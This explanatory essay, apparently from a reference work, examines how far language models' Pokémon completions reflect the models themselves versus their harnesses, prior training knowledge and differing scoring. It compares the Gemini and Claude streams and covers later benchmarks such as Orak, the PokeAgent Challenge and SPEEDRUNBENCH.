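The same software can help one model, barely affect another and hold back a third, so it is difficult to put a single number on how much of any Pokémon win is due to the harness. These runs also show how much had changed since spring 2025. But even the minimal harness read the emulator's memory to draw the text map, so they don't show Pro playing from the screen alone.

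Karten and colleagues report conflicting results on Red for runs that inherited tools from an earlier run and continued to revise them. In the main text, they write that these runs were ahead of those that started from scratch at every milestone. In an appendix, they write that the same kind of run fell behind, and eventually did worse than the minimal harness, after the agent abandoned its inherited helpers for new ones it had not yet debugged. The claim that a harness keeps improving from one game of Red to the next therefore needs another test. This conflict doesn't affect the comparison between the minimal harness and the one built from scratch.

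The experiment also provides only limited evidence about finishing a game, because the third gym comes well before the boulder puzzles and the Elite Four. Karten and colleagues later described the experiment's milestones as early-to-mid. All three models that played were Google's.

### What the models already knew

Pokémon Red and Blue have been popular since the 1990s, so the web text used to train models includes a great deal about them. To measure how much difference this might make, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, asked leading models questions about Pokémon Red and about two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions, new mechanics and little documentation. The models scored almost perfectly on Red but got less than 30 per cent right on questions about how to progress through the fan-made games.

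The researchers also built an agent to play the two fan-made games. It had three levels of control, a memory, and a way of revising its plans. In both games, it failed to obtain a first Pokémon, which was the first major milestone.

The quiz is stronger evidence about knowledge than the agent's failure, which may have another cause. GameBoyWorlds supplies only the picture on the screen, and an agent that can't reliably walk up to an object will get stuck early even if it knows the whole story. Ashok and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, including Red. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3 per cent of the tasks, and errors in reading the screen were a consistent problem in the test. The commercial models tested were all from their makers' lighter ranges.

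Even so, the quiz limits what a win in Pokémon Blue can show, because Gemini did not have to discover that there are eight badges, that a bush needs Cut, or that water-type Pokémon do well against fire. It still had to turn this knowledge into tens of thousands of sensible actions, which took 406.5 hours on the second attempt. This knowledge could also do harm, as in the search for the TEA, but a player who knows the outline of the plot generally has a much easier job than one who doesn't.

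The second run's instruction to disregard prior knowledge only partly deals with this, because a prompt can't remove what the model learned in training. Guidance Gemini's suggestions still came from that training. Yellow Legacy has the same problem because, although it is fan-made, it uses the original games' towns and routes. A cleaner test would put Gemini in one of the unfamiliar games with Zhang's text map and pathfinder, so that it lacked prior knowledge of the game but could still find its way across a room.

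## Google's celebration and the comparison with other models

Google executives were promoting the stream at least two weeks before Gemini won. On 18 April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick posted that Gemini was "making great progress" and had earned its fifth badge. He added that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, joked in reply, "We are working on API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". Both posts appear in a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished.

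When Gemini finished the game, Pichai posted "What a finish!" and thanked Zhang "for creating and running the livestream", along with everyone who had cheered Gemini on. A short blog post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokemon*, reproduces his message. Pichai did not mention the harness or the changes Zhang made to it during the run. On 20 May, at Google's I/O conference, he said that Gemini had collected all eight badges and repeated the joke about Artificial Pokémon Intelligence, which drew laughter and applause, according to PhoneArena. *Google I/O 2025* (2025), the edited transcript that Google published under Pichai's name, omits the remark.

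Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 was more careful than the posts. It presented the two runs as an example of how Gemini 2.5 Pro could be used, described Zhang as an independent developer, and labelled the first run a "development run". It also covered the model's failures at such length that a blog post about it, *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), used them to show how hard it is to build software around a language model.

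Google made the model, publicised the stream and later analysed both runs. Zhang built the harness, ran the stream and decided when to step in. Nothing on record suggests that Google's staff operated the run.

### Gemini and Claude in spring 2025

People were already treating the two streams as a race. TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon* reports that when Gemini reached Lavender Town, a post on X went viral for claiming that it had overtaken Claude, which was stuck at Mt. Moon. After Gemini finished the game, Sportskeeda called the result a significant win over Claude.

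The raw figures appear to favor Gemini heavily. In Anthropic's own test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges in about 35,000 actions. On the public stream, it still had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions, and that run ended before it completed the game. Gemini had five badges after about 68,000 actions and went on to complete the game.

But whether Gemini did better than Claude depends on which Claude result is used. By 19 April Gemini had taken about 13,600 actions per badge. Claude had taken about 11,700 per badge in Anthropic's test, which is slightly better, and more than 66,000 on the public stream. None of these averages is a fair measure of skill, because later badges are harder to reach and the two projects counted actions differently. The gap between Claude's two results does show that a single run is weak evidence of how well a model plays.

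The models also had different kinds of help. The table combines Julian Bradshaw's and qingze's descriptions of the two harnesses with what is known of Zhang's.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Red | Blue |
| Screen | Screenshot with an overlay of coordinates | Screenshot with a grid |
| Facts from the console's memory | Yes, as text | Yes, with more detailed labels for tiles |
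| Map of places already seen | No | Yes, as text |
| Help with routes | A tool that walks to a chosen point on the screen | A second Gemini that plans across any explored area |
| Long-term notes | A knowledge base that Claude edits | Summaries and a list of goals |
| Critic | A second Claude | A second Gemini |

Gemini's text map was probably the most important difference. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes Claude 3.7 as essentially blind between screenshots. After each move it had to work out its position again, and it had no direct signal that it had walked into a tree. The map gave Gemini much of this missing information.

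The route tools are harder to rank. Bradshaw thought Claude's was arguably better because ordinary code carried out the walk without error. A commenter on his post disagreed because Claude could only choose a destination it could already see. If the way around a wall began off the screen, Claude had to find it unaided, whereas Gemini could get a route halfway across a map it had explored. The commenter has the stronger case, since both models struggled most with obstacles that required them to walk away from the goal first.

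Some of Gemini's lead may even have come from a single fact it learned in training. To leave Cerulean City, an early town, the player must use Cut to remove a tree on the east side. The Claude model of the time apparently had not learned this.

Zhang warned against ranking the models. "You can't really make direct comparisons," he wrote on his Twitch page, because they had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion", as quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. Bradshaw agreed, and noted that Google employees had been more willing than Zhang to present the run as a win for Gemini. Kyle Orland made a similar argument in Ars Technica. Briefly's summary of his article identifies the map and the extra information about tiles as Gemini's advantages.

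### Does the help count against Gemini?

A reasonable reply is that practical AI systems also depend on developers who notice where a model fails and build something to compensate. A coding assistant comes with file access, a way to run tests, and instructions that its developers revise after seeing it fail. Few people would call its work illegitimate for that reason, or learn much by testing the model without these aids.

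A result from another set of games supports this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on a set of puzzle games under the official harness. OpenAI then used a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. The model's score tripled, and it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Neither setting provided any information about the puzzles, so a test without them would have badly underestimated the model.

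The reply is a good defence of Zhang's project, but it gives less support to the claim that Gemini is better than Claude, because changing the software around a model can triple its score. If practical systems are combinations of model and harness, it is fairer to say that Gemini with Zhang's harness got further than Claude with Hershey's. TechRadar made a related point, writing that the win showed "how much human effort still goes into making AI seem autonomous".

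The obvious way to compare the models is to give them the same software. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play several video games, did this with Pokémon Red. It ran each model three times and averaged the scores:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 |
| o3-mini | 0.0 |

All six small open models in the test also scored zero. Gemini scored 83.3 whether it received text alone or text and images, which fits Zhang's finding that it could play without seeing the screen.

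Gemini was therefore probably somewhat better than Claude 3.7 at playing Pokémon from text. The difference in *Orak* is much smaller than in the public streams, where Gemini finished the game and Claude got stuck after three badges. Three trials per model is also a small sample, and success at the scale of this benchmark does not guarantee success over a whole game. An independent experimenter who tried both models with the same simple harness also thought the difference was subtle, finding Gemini a little better at identifying objects and clearly better at drawing itself a map, but Claude quicker to give up on a hopeless plan.

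A closer test would have run Claude 3.7 in Zhang's finished harness. In *Research Notes*, the same experimenter considered something similar, which was to give Claude a map of explored places and a helper devoted to navigation. One reason was cost, since getting through Mt. Moon with the existing setup might have taken 50,000 steps and about $1,500.

### Was Gemini the first?

A computer program had finished this game before Gemini did. PokeBotBad, which follows a route planned for speed, completed Pokémon Red in 1 hour 48 minutes 27 seconds in February 2017. No human player beat that time under the same rules for almost a year. People worked out the program's strategy in advance, so many would call it a script rather than AI, but by that standard a chess program with hand-written rules might not count as AI either.

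In February 2025, the month before Zhang's stream began, a small neural network finished Pokémon Red. It had trained by reinforcement learning, playing repeatedly and adjusting itself to earn more reward. Its developers tailored the rewards to the game. For example, the network earned a bonus for exploring certain places until it had done what it needed to do there.

This is easy to confuse with a paper from the same month, *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which described agents that had not yet tackled cutting trees or solving puzzles, both of which the full game requires. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites that paper for a completion of Red by reinforcement learning, which did happen but is not reported there.

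Both of these earlier programs played Red, which differs from Blue mainly in which creatures appear. It is therefore more useful to describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first large language model publicly known to complete either game than as the first AI to finish Blue. Earlier attempts with language models, including Claude's, had stopped well short. Another, by the start-up nunu.ai, had reached the third badge of Pokémon Emerald with an agent that relied on human intervention and route-finding code.

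This narrower claim is also more interesting, because Zhang used a general-purpose model that people were using to write emails and software, and he did not retrain it for the game. PokeBotBad could only play Pokémon, and the February network had learned by playing Red.

### Counting hours and steps

Other language models soon finished the game, and news reports began to treat their totals as records. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had needed 18,184, and its headline added that Claude, Gemini and o3 "aren't even close". In September 2026 a run called Jev completed Red in 37 hours 40 minutes and 16,150 decisions, using route-finding code and a guide to the game.

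| Completion | Decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | About 106,500 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | 36,801 | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | 18,184 | Not given |
| GPT-5 | 6,470 | Not given |
| Jev | 16,150 | 37 hours 40 minutes |

Jev made slightly less than half as many decisions as Gemini did in its second run and took less than a tenth of the time. Neither ratio isolates the effect of the model, because Jev had a guide and route-finding code that Gemini did not have.

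Step counts are no more reliable as a measure. GPT-5's total counts the model's decisions, although TechRadar described it as the number of steps the main character had to take. A developer can therefore lower the total by letting the model send more button presses at a time. On the Claude stream, Claude Opus 4.7, which finished Red in May 2026, was allowed to queue longer sequences than earlier Claude models, which partly explains its lower step count. It may have pressed more buttons than its predecessor to make the same progress.

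Time and step count can rank players differently even when all of them follow the same rules. In the second half of 2025, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues organised a competition to reach and beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. The winning team, Heatz, took 40 minutes 13 seconds and 1,608 steps. A team called Deepest used the fewest steps, 649, but came fifth on time. Heatz had used a language model to write scripts for parts of the route, then trained neural networks to imitate and improve on them. The resulting player needed more decisions than Deepest's but made each one very quickly.

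A 2026 benchmark paper, discussed below, gives Gemini's time as 406.5 hours "over two attempts", but the second run alone took that long.

### Separating the model from its software

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues argue that the early Pokémon runs made it impossible to tell whether success came from the model, the way the developer organised the system, or built-in assumptions that made the screen easier to interpret. They ask whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. There is no good way to answer, because the runs used different games, harnesses and scoring.

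The common test covered the same stretch of Pokémon Emerald, divided into 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning lengthens a run. Five leading models used the same harness, which included route-finding code and helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking progress. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, although it used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as Gemini's. GPT-5.2 came in between. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes.

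Without a harness, the models completed effectively 0 per cent of the task. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did not solve the problem either. These tools give a model memory and a way to act, but over thousands of decisions the models misjudged their progress and lost their place in the game.

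This strongly supports the view that Zhang's software was necessary in 2025. But a common harness doesn't necessarily measure the model alone, because the organisers had to choose particular helpers and prompts, and those may suit one company's models better than another's. In the later experiment with self-revising harnesses, the same kind of software made a strong model cheaper to run and made a weak one perform worse. Google DeepMind also helped fund the challenge, and one of the paper's authors worked there. These ties are relevant when a Gemini model comes first, though the organisers released their code for others to check.

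### Later completions with less help

The finding about models without a harness was soon out of date. Zhang had already begun to remove the help that critics objected to. Notes on his Twitch stream describe a run of Pokémon Blue, completed around March 2026, in which Gemini no longer had the explored map, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder helper, or data on which tiles it could walk across. It could still write Python programs to find routes. Claude finished Pokémon Red about two months later with broadly comparable help, including a tool for zooming in on parts of the screen. These runs show that a language model could finish the game without Zhang's most disputed additions. They cannot settle which company's model was better in 2025, because both companies' models had improved since then.

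In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed FireRed without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The company published no step count, cost or number of attempts. OpenAI mentioned in passing the following month that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed.

qingze tested the first part of Anthropic's claim with a deliberately bare harness. On each turn Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns the harness replaced the history with a summary that the model had written. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, while playing a Chinese fan translation. At that pace the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost somewhere in the low thousands of dollars.

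The logs also showed how much the model still relied on its existing knowledge of Pokémon with the map and pathfinder removed, even though the prompt told it to ignore that knowledge. It wrote down the details of an early errand 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel to deliver, and it recognised an opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team.

*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on Pokémon Blue. The benchmark measures how fast models can reach a goal in nine games, and in Blue the goal is the first badge. The models all work from screenshots and use the same general-purpose software. The researchers measure speed in frames, the images the game draws about 60 times a second.

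| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

Kimi K3, an open model, stalled before the errand that earns the player a Pokédex, the game's electronic encyclopaedia. But in spring 2025, models without a carefully built harness had trouble leaving the first bedroom. The record in the table belongs to an expert who had practised one route for speed, so even Grok's time is not necessarily slow for a first attempt.

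The models were much worse at improving a route they already had. In a second test, the researchers gave them the full list of button presses from Opus 5's run and let them edit and replay it 200 times. None made it more than 1 per cent faster, although about three-quarters of the frames were avoidable, judging by the human record. The models did not see the screen in this test and got only one result for each edit. In a simpler platform game, Fujinuma and colleagues found that models improved greatly when they could try up to 200 versions before submitting one, but the team did not report that test for Pokémon.
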